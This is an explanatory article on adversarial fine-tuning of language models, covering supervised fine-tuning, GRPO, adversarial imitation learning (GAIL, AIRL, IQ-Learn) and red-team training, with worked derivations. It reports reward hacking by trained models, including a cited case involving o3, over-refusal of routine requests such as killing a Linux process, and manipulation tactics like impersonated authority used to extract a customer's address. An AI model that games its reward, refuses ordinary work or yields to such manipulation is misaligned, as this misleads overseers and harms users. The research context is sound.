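# Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models and Its Relation to Imitation Learning

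## Fine-tuning, imitation and two kinds of adversary

Adversarial fine-tuning adjusts a language model by training it against an opponent, usually another language model. The opponent can be a discriminator, which estimates whether an answer came from the model or from a set of reference answers, or a red-teamer, which writes inputs meant to make the model misbehave. The discriminator comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone doing it well. Red-teaming comes from safety testing. Both methods build on the two ordinary ways of fine-tuning a model, and each addresses a gap in them.

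### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, the software draws one, and the cycle repeats on the longer text. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

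In reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. A robot's policy acts many times before anyone can tell whether it did well. Language-model training usually simplifies this by treating one prompt and one response as the whole episode, and the response as a single action with a single score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, justify the same simplification by noting that nothing around the model changes while it writes, except that the text gets longer. The simplification fits less well once a model calls tools or holds a long conversation, because later inputs then depend on what it did earlier.

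Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that a policy gives to possible replies. For example, the prompt for an online shop's customer-service assistant might be a message about a missing parcel. The policy gives a fair probability to replies that apologise and check the tracking number, a smaller one to replies that invent a delivery date, and ideally a tiny one to replies that include another customer's address.

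### Supervised fine-tuning

Suppose the shop has kept thousands of replies written by its best human agents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes each customer message with the human reply to it and adjusts the model to make that reply more probable:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\log \pi(y\mid x)]$$

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so training raises the probability of each token the human agent wrote, given the message and the reply so far. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training a search agent, reports that a few thousand examples are enough for a model's output to start to look like them. That agent needed a round of SFT before its outputs were well-formed enough to grade in reinforcement learning.

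In imitation learning terms, the human agents are the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve the word "demonstrations" for records that contain both the situations an expert faced and the actions the expert took. A message paired with a reply provides both. The oldest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as supervised prediction of the expert's actions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Pomerleau (1991) for this method and calls SFT closely related to it. The SFT objective is in fact the general objective of behavioural cloning with the negative log-probability as its loss, which is the choice Zhang and colleagues make.

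### Reinforcement learning on a reward

The other ordinary method needs no example replies. It needs a reward, a number $r(x,y)$ that scores whatever the model wrote. The model answers, the reward scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of an earlier version of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

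$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are equal. Here it is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the new policy's own replies, so it becomes large when the new policy often writes things the old one would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. The penalty protects the model's existing general abilities and limits the damage a faulty reward can do.

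Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to carry out this optimisation. *SPS* (2026) names Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as one of the most widely used for language models, and its main idea takes only a little arithmetic. For one prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards:

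$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 replies to the missing-parcel message, and four earn a reward of 1 while twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each good reply has an advantage of about 1.73 and each bad one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the good replies and lowers it for those in the bad ones. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities. This method doesn't need an example of a good reply, but if all 16 replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

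In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, a fixed program that checks the answer, such as a set of unit tests for code. RLVR was used to train the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 on. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained by GRPO with 16 answers per question, a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and no SFT beforehand. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Several later reasoning models were trained without the KL penalty, which Lambert connects partly with verifiers being harder to exploit than learned reward models.

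### What imitation leaves out

During SFT the model learns to predict each token of a reply that a competent person wrote, given the correct text before it. In use, the model continues its own text, which may contain mistakes. If the shop's assistant gets the order number wrong in its second sentence, it must continue from a situation that the archive of good replies may not contain. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) accordingly finds SFT especially vulnerable when the training text differs sharply from what the model will go on to produce.

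In the classical analysis, if a cloned policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's own text, its total error over $H$ steps can grow like $H^2\epsilon$, because a mistake puts the policy in an unfamiliar context, where further mistakes are more likely. This is the standard argument for training a policy on contexts it has generated itself.

It may not be the main problem for language models, though. Zhang and colleagues built experts that their student models could in principle match exactly, by improving a base model with reinforcement learning. They then trained fresh copies of the base model on the expert's answers to number puzzles and to school and competition mathematics problems. Plain SFT matched the expert, and training on the student's own answers, with the expert supplying probabilities for them, did not further improve accuracy or speed. SFT fell well short only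 when the demonstrations came from a source the student could not represent, such as the far larger model, with over 95% accuracy, used for school mathematics. Their explanation is that such an expert may almost never write the answers that the weaker student could learn to write, so the demonstrations lack the examples the student most needs.

That finding narrows the complaint against SFT but does not remove it. SFT usually trains a modest model on the work of skilled people or of a much stronger model, and such a student probably cannot represent the expert.

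*What Broke & Why* points out that imitation is also limited to what someone can demonstrate, which excludes anything people can only judge. The model copies the expert's actions without learning why they were good, and it can perform no better than the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat this ceiling on performance as part of the design, since most imitation methods aim to reproduce an expert and only a few try to improve on one.

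### What a fixed reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning does train on the model's own attempts, including its mistakes, but the reward can be hard to specify. The shop can write a program that checks whether a promised refund matches the order database, but not one that checks whether a reply would calm an angry customer. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific work, where an expert may recognise a well-designed protocol at a glance but be unable to write a scoring rule for it.

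Even when a verifier exists, it checks only part of what people want. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty Python programs. The demonstrations were 22,000 human-written fixes, and the verifier was a set of unit tests. SFT produced small, human-looking edits that often failed to fix the bug. RLVR produced fixes that passed the tests far more often, but the model rewrote the program from scratch, which the prompt had told it not to do. A programmer reviewing the change would want a small edit that also fixes the bug.

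One remedy is to use a learned score, either from a reward model or from a language model with frozen weights that grades answers against a written rubric. This introduces reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used in training no longer carried over to the other. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with rubrics, where the reward used in training kept climbing while a clean version of it stalled or fell. The damage can be hard to see from outside. Some of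 the affected models lost almost nothing on a general chat benchmark, perhaps because the language model that graded the benchmark also rewarded the tricks they had learned.

Developers limit their use of learned rewards because of this problem. DeepSeek-AI used none for reasoning tasks, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. Verifiers do not fully prevent the problem either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) collects cases from outside evaluations of models that use tools, including METR's report of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3.

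### An opponent that supplies the reward

A discriminator is one response to both gaps. The shop again starts from its archive of good replies, but no longer asks the assistant to copy them token by token. The assistant writes its own reply to each customer message. A second model, the discriminator, sees a message with a reply and estimates the probability that the reply came from the archive. That probability becomes the assistant's reward, and GRPO or a similar method does the rest. Training then alternates: the discriminator updates on the assistant's newest replies, and the assistant updates on the discriminator's newest scores. This is adversarial imitation learning, and the alternation is co-training. (Its objective is a min-max problem, in which one model raises a quantity that the other lowers.)

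The assistant is now trained on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, and nobody has to write a scoring rule. The reward also changes during training. If the assistant learns that long replies with a cheerful greeting score well, it will soon produce so many that length and greeting no longer distinguish its replies from the human ones, and the next update of the discriminator must use other features. Bou and colleagues, who call their discriminator a judge, argue that with capable models this pressure works as a curriculum, moving from surface features towards substance. They also acknowledge that training may never get beyond surface features.

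Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described this idea for assistants in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They noted that anyone who has expert examples but no record of bad answers can produce the bad answers by sampling from a model, then train a discriminator on both. The method needs demonstrations and rewards resemblance to them, so if the shop's agents habitually promised refunds too freely, a good discriminator will reward the assistant for doing the same.

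### An opponent that supplies the input

Suppose someone writes to the assistant claiming to work in the shop's fraud department and demands the address on another customer's order. An archive of everyday conversations contains few or no messages like this. The assistant could therefore pass the discriminator's test completely and still give out the address.

Such attempts are a practical concern. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) considers retail assistants that may cancel an order only within 24 hours of purchase or before it ships, and customers who try to talk them out of the rule. Its attacking system first extracts the relevant parts of the company's policy and then plans an approach over several steps. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) lists tactics that users may combine in a conversation, including urgency, impersonated authority and invented policies. It stresses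 that the stakes are higher when a model has access to private data, because a bad reply can then leak it.

In red-team training, an attacker model writes such messages and the assistant, as defender, must respond to them. The reward comes from a safety judge, a separate model or rule that decides whether the response did harm. DeepSeek-AI's safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, could fill this role. The judge usually stays fixed while the attacker and defender train, so it can be exploited like any other fixed reward.

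The simplest exploit is to refuse every request, because a model that answers nothing can't leak anything. Lambert recalls chat models in 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine operation, apparently because of the verb. This is called over-refusal, and a shop would notice it quickly. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) guards against it by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training and giving a separate reward for handling them properly.

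### One word for both

The discriminator controls the reward but does not change the customers' messages, and it requires demonstrations. The red-teamer controls the inputs and requires a separate safety judge to score the replies. The assistant succeeds against a discriminator when the discriminator classifies the reply as a human agent's, and against a red-teamer when the manipulation fails.

Researchers use "adversarial" both for training an attacker against a defender and for training a generator against a discriminator, and they sometimes explain one by the other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its attacker and defender to a generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. The comparison is fair in that the attacker's and defender's rewards have opposite signs. But the attacker does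 not judge the defender's answers, and the defender does not learn by imitation.

Confusing the two methods matters in practice because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. An experiment in which adversarial fine-tuning made an assistant's replies sound more human is no reason to trust it with customers' addresses. Likewise, an assistant that withstands every known manipulation may still write formulaic replies. Writers can avoid the confusion by calling training with a discriminator "adversarial imitation learning" and training against an attacker "adversarial training" or "red-team training".

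## How adversarial imitation learning works

The discriminator came to imitation learning from the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for generating images. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a picture, and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that picture $x$ is real. Both networks act on the same quantity:

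$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving high probabilities to real pictures and low ones to generated pictures. The generator lowers it by producing pictures that the discriminator rates as real. The two networks take turns, with one or more small updates of $D$ and then one of $G$, because training the discriminator to completion before every change to the generator would be slow and would overfit a limited set of pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the distribution of generated pictures converges to the data distribution if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every turn, but real networks meet neither condition.

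An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradients, because a small change in a pixel makes a small change in $D$. A robot and a language model cannot learn this way, because there is no known formula for how the robot's movements affect the physical world, and the language model picks whole words, which cannot change by small amounts. Imitation learning therefore uses the discriminator's output as a reward and maximizes it with reinforcement learning.

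### From inferring rewards to matching behaviour

The other method behind adversarial imitation learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it as a way of finding out why the expert acts, rather than only how, as in ordinary imitation. A developer can then run reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, possibly in a new setting. However, many rewards explain the same behaviour (a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal), and the older algorithms had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each reward they tested.

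Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out which policy results from inferring a reward and then training on it. They describe this policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action $a$ in each situation $s$, with later steps counting for less. The resulting policy's occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and the penalty placed on candidate rewards determines what "close" means. With no penalty, the match must be exact, which is useless in practice because a policy fitted to a finite set of demonstrations could then never do anything absent from them.

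Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns closeness into the best score a discriminator can achieve. Their method, GAIL, skips the explicit reward and solves

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\rho$ is the expert's distribution and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's actions are. Ho and Ermon define $D$ as the probability that the policy produced the pair, so the formula above swaps their $D$ and $1-D$. As in the shop example, training alternates between updating the discriminator on the policy's latest attempts and updating the policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. Each policy update stays close to the old policy in KL divergence.

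The experiments covered nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. GAIL generally saved demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

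### What the best discriminator computes

The theory is easiest to see with a single prompt and complete answers. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the demonstrators give answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of answers from both, answer $y$ contributes

$$\rho(y)\log D(y)+\pi(y)\log(1-D(y))$$

to its objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $\rho(y)/D(y)=\pi(y)/(1-D(y))$, and therefore

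$$D^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}$$

The best discriminator's output, $D^*$, is the share of the appearances of $y$ that came from the demonstrators. Rearranging gives $D^*/(1-D^*)=\rho/\pi$. A classifier trained only on samples thus recovers the ratio of two probabilities, even though $\rho$, the probability that a human agent would have written a particular reply, is unknown.

Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $\rho$ and $\pi$, minus $\log 4$. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences of $\rho$ and $\pi$ from their midpoint $m=(\rho+\pi)/2$. It is zero only when the policy matches the demonstrators, in which case $D^*$ is 1/2 for every answer.

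Suppose only two answers are possible. The expert gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then $D^*(A)=0.8/1.3=0.615$ and $D^*(B)=0.2/0.7=0.286$. The policy gives A less often than the expert does, so the discriminator scores A higher than B.

### How the reward determines the divergence

A developer still has to turn $D$ into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate design decision in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The discriminator estimates the ratio $\rho/\pi$, and the developer chooses a function that maps this ratio to a reward. The policy is trained to maximize the average reward over its own answers. For example, if the reward is the log-ratio $\log D-\log(1-D)$, the best discriminator gives $\log(\rho/\pi)$. Its average under $\pi$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\rho)$,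 so raising the average reward lowers that divergence.

Using $D$ itself as the reward takes one more line of algebra. The average is $\sum_y \rho\pi/(\rho+\pi)$, and since $4\rho\pi=(\rho+\pi)^2-(\rho-\pi)^2$,

$$\sum_y\frac{\rho\,\pi}{\rho+\pi}=\frac{1-\Delta_{LC}}{2},\qquad \Delta_{LC}=\frac12\sum_y\frac{(\rho-\pi)^2}{\rho+\pi}$$

$\Delta_{LC}$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, scaled to run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the two-answer case, the divergence is 0.099, which gives an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for a perfect imitator.

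| Reward | Value for A | Value for B | Average under the policy | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | −0.49 | −1.25 | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,m)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\rho)-\log 2$ | no lower limit |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.96 | 0.34 | $\log 2-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,m)$ | no upper limit |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 0.47 | −0.92 | $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\rho)$ | none |
| $D$ | 0.62 | 0.29 | $(1-\Delta_{LC})/2$ | 0 to 1 |

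All four rewards rank A above B, but they differ in how strongly they respond to extreme ratios. An answer that the policy often gives and the expert almost never does can get a very large penalty under the log-ratio, but at worst a reward near zero under $D$. Damani and colleagues used $D$ because rewards with fixed limits make the policy's updates less noisy.

The averages in the table assume a discriminator that has caught up with the policy, whereas a policy update treats the discriminator as frozen. The resulting slopes agree for the log-ratio but can differ for other rewards. For $-\log(1-D)$, the frozen update follows the slope of the whole Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the label Chirra and colleagues give this reward. Damani and colleagues call it "one-sided" because its average contains only one of the two KL terms. Following the slope of the Le Cam divergence exactly would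 require the reward $D^2$ rather than $D$. Because $D$ and $D^2$ rank answers identically, this difference changes the path of training but not the point where it can settle, $\pi=\rho$.

The divergence also does not determine which reward function works best. Chirra and colleagues ran an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed new reward functions, and they kept those that brought the trained policy closest to the expert. The best one outperformed the standard functions on simulated control tasks and simple video games not used in the search, even though the search did not require reward functions to meet the conditions for corresponding to a divergence.

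### Why the two models must take turns

In the two-answer case, training can also go wrong if the discriminator isn't updated often enough. With $D$ frozen at 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B, a policy that gives A with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $0.615p+0.286(1-p)$. This is highest at $p=1$, so a policy trained for long enough gives only A. A discriminator refitted to that policy has $D(A)=0.8/1.8=0.444$ and $D(B)=0.2/0.2=1$, so it scores B higher. The policy's true average reward has fallen from 0.45 to 0.444, so it is now a slightly worse imitator by the Le Cam measure. If the policy then switches entirely to B, the next refitted discriminator scores A higher again. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of the same problem in image generation, where a generator trained too long without an update of $D$ produces too little variety.

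Limiting each policy step prevents the swing. Suppose the policy maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy of the previous round, $\pi_k$. The best new policy has a closed form:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

With the log-ratio reward and $\beta=1$, the exponential is $\rho/\pi_k$, so the old policy cancels and $\pi_{k+1}=\rho$. In the example, A gets $0.5\times1.6=0.8$ and B gets $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, so the policy matches the expert after one step. With $\beta=2$, the first step raises A's probability only to 0.67, and later rounds bring it closer to 0.8. With $\beta=0.5$, the first step overshoots to 0.94. Self-play fine-tuning uses the same closed form to avoid needing a separate discriminator.

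For this to work, the penalty must measure distance from the previous round's model. Many fine-tuning recipes penalise distance from the original model throughout training, which biases the result toward that model however long training runs. With the log-ratio reward, $\beta=1$ and an original model at 0.5, for example, training settles at 0.67. A small penalty coefficient makes the bias negligible.

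Matching the target distribution exactly also requires a perfect discriminator. In practice, the discriminator estimates the ratio from limited samples, and its errors enter the policy through the exponential.

### Recovering a reward that lasts

When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and no longer prefers one action to another. A developer who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere is left with nothing. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator to avoid this. Their method, AIRL, uses

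$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The discriminator's formula includes the policy's probability directly, so the network learns only $f$. The log-ratio reward then becomes $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the learned reward plus a bonus for variety. At the optimum, $D$ is still 1/2, but $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy and so encodes the expert's preferences.

That record can still mislead when the environment changes. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward does not change the best behaviour in the original environment. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the situation, $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. The demonstrations therefore cannot show whether the reward includes such a term, which may favour the wrong behaviour in an altered environment. Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward that depends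 only on the situation and a separate term of this form that captures any such addition.

They tested the idea by training a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and then disabling two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, reused without changes, scored −59 and did not move the ant forward. AIRL and GAIL performed about equally when nothing changed between training and test.

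AIRL is usually described as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\rho)$. *f-IRL* (2020) argues that this does not strictly hold over pairs of situations and actions, because AIRL's discriminator compares only action probabilities and does not account for how often each policy reaches a situation. This objection does not apply when the expert and the policy face the same situations equally often, as they do when both answer the same prompts with complete replies.

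### What changes for text

A language model fits this framework if the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) set the problem up this way in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each new situation is the existing text with the chosen token added to the end, so a language model needs only computation to practise, whereas a robot must try a movement to find out where it leads.

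The discriminator can score each token or the whole reply. Scoring the whole reply is the usual simplification. It treats the reply as a single action that is taken in response to the prompt and receives one score, a setup known in reinforcement learning as a contextual bandit. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The derivations above then apply directly, with $y$ as a complete reply.

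The hidden reward terms that AIRL is designed to remove also matter less when a language model writes a single reply. Without discounting, the terms $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ add up over the reply to a constant that depends only on the prompt (taking $\Phi$ as zero after the last token). GRPO removes this constant by subtracting the average reward for each prompt. The problem returns for a model that calls tools or talks to customers over many turns, because its environment can change between training and use.

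Scoring whole replies gives the policy one number for hundreds of tokens and no indication of which of them mattered. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on entire sequences of robot movements easily overfitted and failed on all but the simplest task. Their networks started from random weights and had 50 demonstrations. A discriminator built on a pretrained language model and trained on thousands of demonstrations should overfit less, but it can still memorise them.

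### When it can beat supervised fine-tuning

SFT also minimises a divergence, since maximising the probability of the demonstrations is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi)$, where $\rho$ is the expert's distribution and $\pi$ is the policy's. This divergence is zero exactly when those used in adversarial imitation are zero, so the two methods have the same solution given unlimited demonstrations and a policy able to represent the expert. Any advantage of one over the other must come from limited data, a policy that cannot represent the expert, or easier optimisation.

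In robotics, the main argument for adversarial imitation learning is that data is limited. When a policy is cloned from few demonstrations, its mistakes compound, and practice with a discriminator teaches it to recover from them. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) therefore stresses that GAIL and AIRL match how often the expert visits each situation, whereas cloning matches only what the expert does in that situation.

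The argument is weaker for text. KL divergences add up along a reply, so SFT's loss over all the tokens already measures the divergence between whole replies. If that total is $K$, then for any way of scoring replies between 0 and 1, the policy's average score can fall below the expert's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A total of 0.02 thus allows a shortfall of at most 0.1, however long the reply is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds on this kind of reasoning to show that cloning with the logarithmic loss need not require more demonstrations as the task gets longer, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range, the set of candidate policies does not grow with length, and that set contains the expert. The classical error bound grows with the square of the length because it controls mistakes one step at a time and lets the total reward grow with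 the number of steps.

In practice, the condition most likely to fail is that the set contains the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where no policy in the set can represent the expert, and compares the trained policy with the best one in the set. With next-token prediction, the gap can grow with the length of the text. A more robust version of the loss keeps this growth roughly proportional to length, and no next-token loss can do better. Methods that compare whole sequences can avoid the growth in principle, but the paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm avoids it altogether for one simple family of models. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that SFT fell short only when the student could not represent the expert.

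A limited policy can go wrong in different ways depending on which divergence it is trained to minimize. Suppose the shop's agents answer complaints about missing parcels with refunds and replacements equally often, and write nonsense once in a thousand replies. A weak model can learn only one of two policies. The first offers a refund 98% of the time, with 1% each for replacements and nonsense, and the second produces all three equally often. The divergence used by SFT, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi)$, is 1.61 for the first policy and 0.40 for the second, so SFT selects the one that writes nonsense in a third of its replies. The first policy scores worse because it rarely offers a replacement, and this divergence is large when the model rarely does something the expert often does. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\rho)$, is 0.64 for the first policy and 1.67 for the second,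 so the log-ratio reward selects the one that nearly always offers refunds, which is sensible but monotonous.

A discriminator alone doesn't guarantee this result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.19 for the refund habit and 0.13 for the even mixture, and the Le Cam divergence is 0.32 and 0.20, so both measures favor the even mixture, as SFT does. Whether training favors sensible or varied output therefore depends largely on the reward function.

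Another possible advantage is that judging may be easier to learn than writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training through a reward model often beats fitting the policy directly to human preferences, even though neither the reward model nor samples from the policy add information beyond those preferences. The explanation it finds best supported is that a simple reward model is easier to learn than a good policy, and that reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The same could hold for a discriminator. It would need to learn a fairly simple difference between human replies and the model's, such as whether a reply addresses the complaint, and the policy would learn to write replies that do. This advantage disappears if good replies differ from bad ones only in ways as complex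 as writing itself.

Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy, the equivalent of an SFT model, to reduce the interaction with the environment that training needs, but this has helped little on control tasks. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward. Their bound on the gap between expert and learner contains one term for the initial policy's error and another for the initial reward's. Cloning reduces the first, but a randomly initialised reward leaves the second large, and early training on that reward degrades the cloned policy. They instead use the cloned policy's log-probabilities as the initial reward. These approximate the logarithm of the expert's policy, which AIRL's $f$ also converges to.

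### Supervised fine-tuning as a special case

Wulfmeier and colleagues connected the two approaches in a single formula. They started from IQ-Learn, a 2021 method by Garg and colleagues that matches the expert's behaviour without a discriminator. For any given reward, the best policy with an entropy bonus has a known form, so the reward can be rewritten in terms of that policy and a value function $v(s)$, which estimates how much reward is still to come from situation $s$. The contest between policy and reward then collapses into one minimisation. With the $\chi^2$ divergence, which squares differences between probabilities, the loss averaged over the demonstrations is

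$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2$$

The first term is SFT. The expression in brackets is proportional to the reward implied by the policy and the value function, so the second term keeps implied rewards small. It also links the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows, so later parts of a demonstration can influence earlier choices. At $\lambda=0$ only SFT remains, so SFT can be seen as inverse reinforcement learning without the term that accounts for the consequences of each choice.

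The experiments tested T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. These models are small and old by current standards. IQ-Learn gave small gains in task performance over SFT and larger gains in output diversity. The performance gains were greater when target texts were long or training data was limited. On the smallest summarisation sets, SFT overfitted and got worse as training continued, while IQ-Learn did not. The implied reward also correlated somewhat with output quality. Its rank correlation with a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a reward derived from SFT. Its rank correlation with answer correctness in mathematics was only 0.17.

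Most of these gains came from training on the fixed demonstrations alone. Adding the model's own samples improved diversity considerably but task performance very little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT's main weakness is that it doesn't give the model practice on its own mistakes. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that a model has little chance to recover during ordinary text generation because it cannot delete a wrong token, whereas a robot that has drifted off course can steer back.

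GAIL, the method with an actual discriminator, gave less encouraging results. On T5 it worked only when training started from an SFT checkpoint and the loss included an SFT term, and on PaLM 2 it was very hard to stabilise. It was also slower. For the smallest T5 model, an SFT update took 189 milliseconds and an IQ-Learn update took 196, while a GAIL update took 451, plus about as long again to generate the samples.

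## Early text generators trained against a discriminator

Researchers began training text generators against discriminators in 2016, and the systems they built over the next few years are now mainly of historical interest. Most performed worse than models trained with maximum likelihood, the same objective as SFT. Researchers at the time called the policy a generator.

### Getting a gradient through a sampled word

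A text generator cannot use the discriminator's gradient as an image generator does, because words cannot change by small amounts. The generator also samples words at random, so a tiny change in its probabilities usually leaves the sampled word, and therefore the discriminator's score, unchanged.

One way around this is to skip the sampling and give the discriminator the policy's whole list of next-word probabilities. As de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, explain, such substitutes make the gradient less noisy but biased. They also worked badly. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, asked people to rate sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. Two models of this type averaged 1.4 and 1.9, an ordinary language model 3.4 and real sentences 4.3. (Most of the better models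 in that study had first had maximum-likelihood training, which these two lacked.)

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, kept the sampling and used reinforcement learning instead. The discriminator's score $D(y)$ for a finished sentence $y$ became the reward, and the policy gradient follows from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[D(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[D(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

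The right-hand side needs the discriminator's score but not its gradient, so it doesn't matter that words are discrete.

### The SeqGAN loop

SeqGAN's policy was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers, and its discriminator was a small convolutional network. SeqGAN first trained the policy on real text by maximum likelihood, then trained the discriminator to distinguish real sentences from the policy's. After that, it alternated between training the two.

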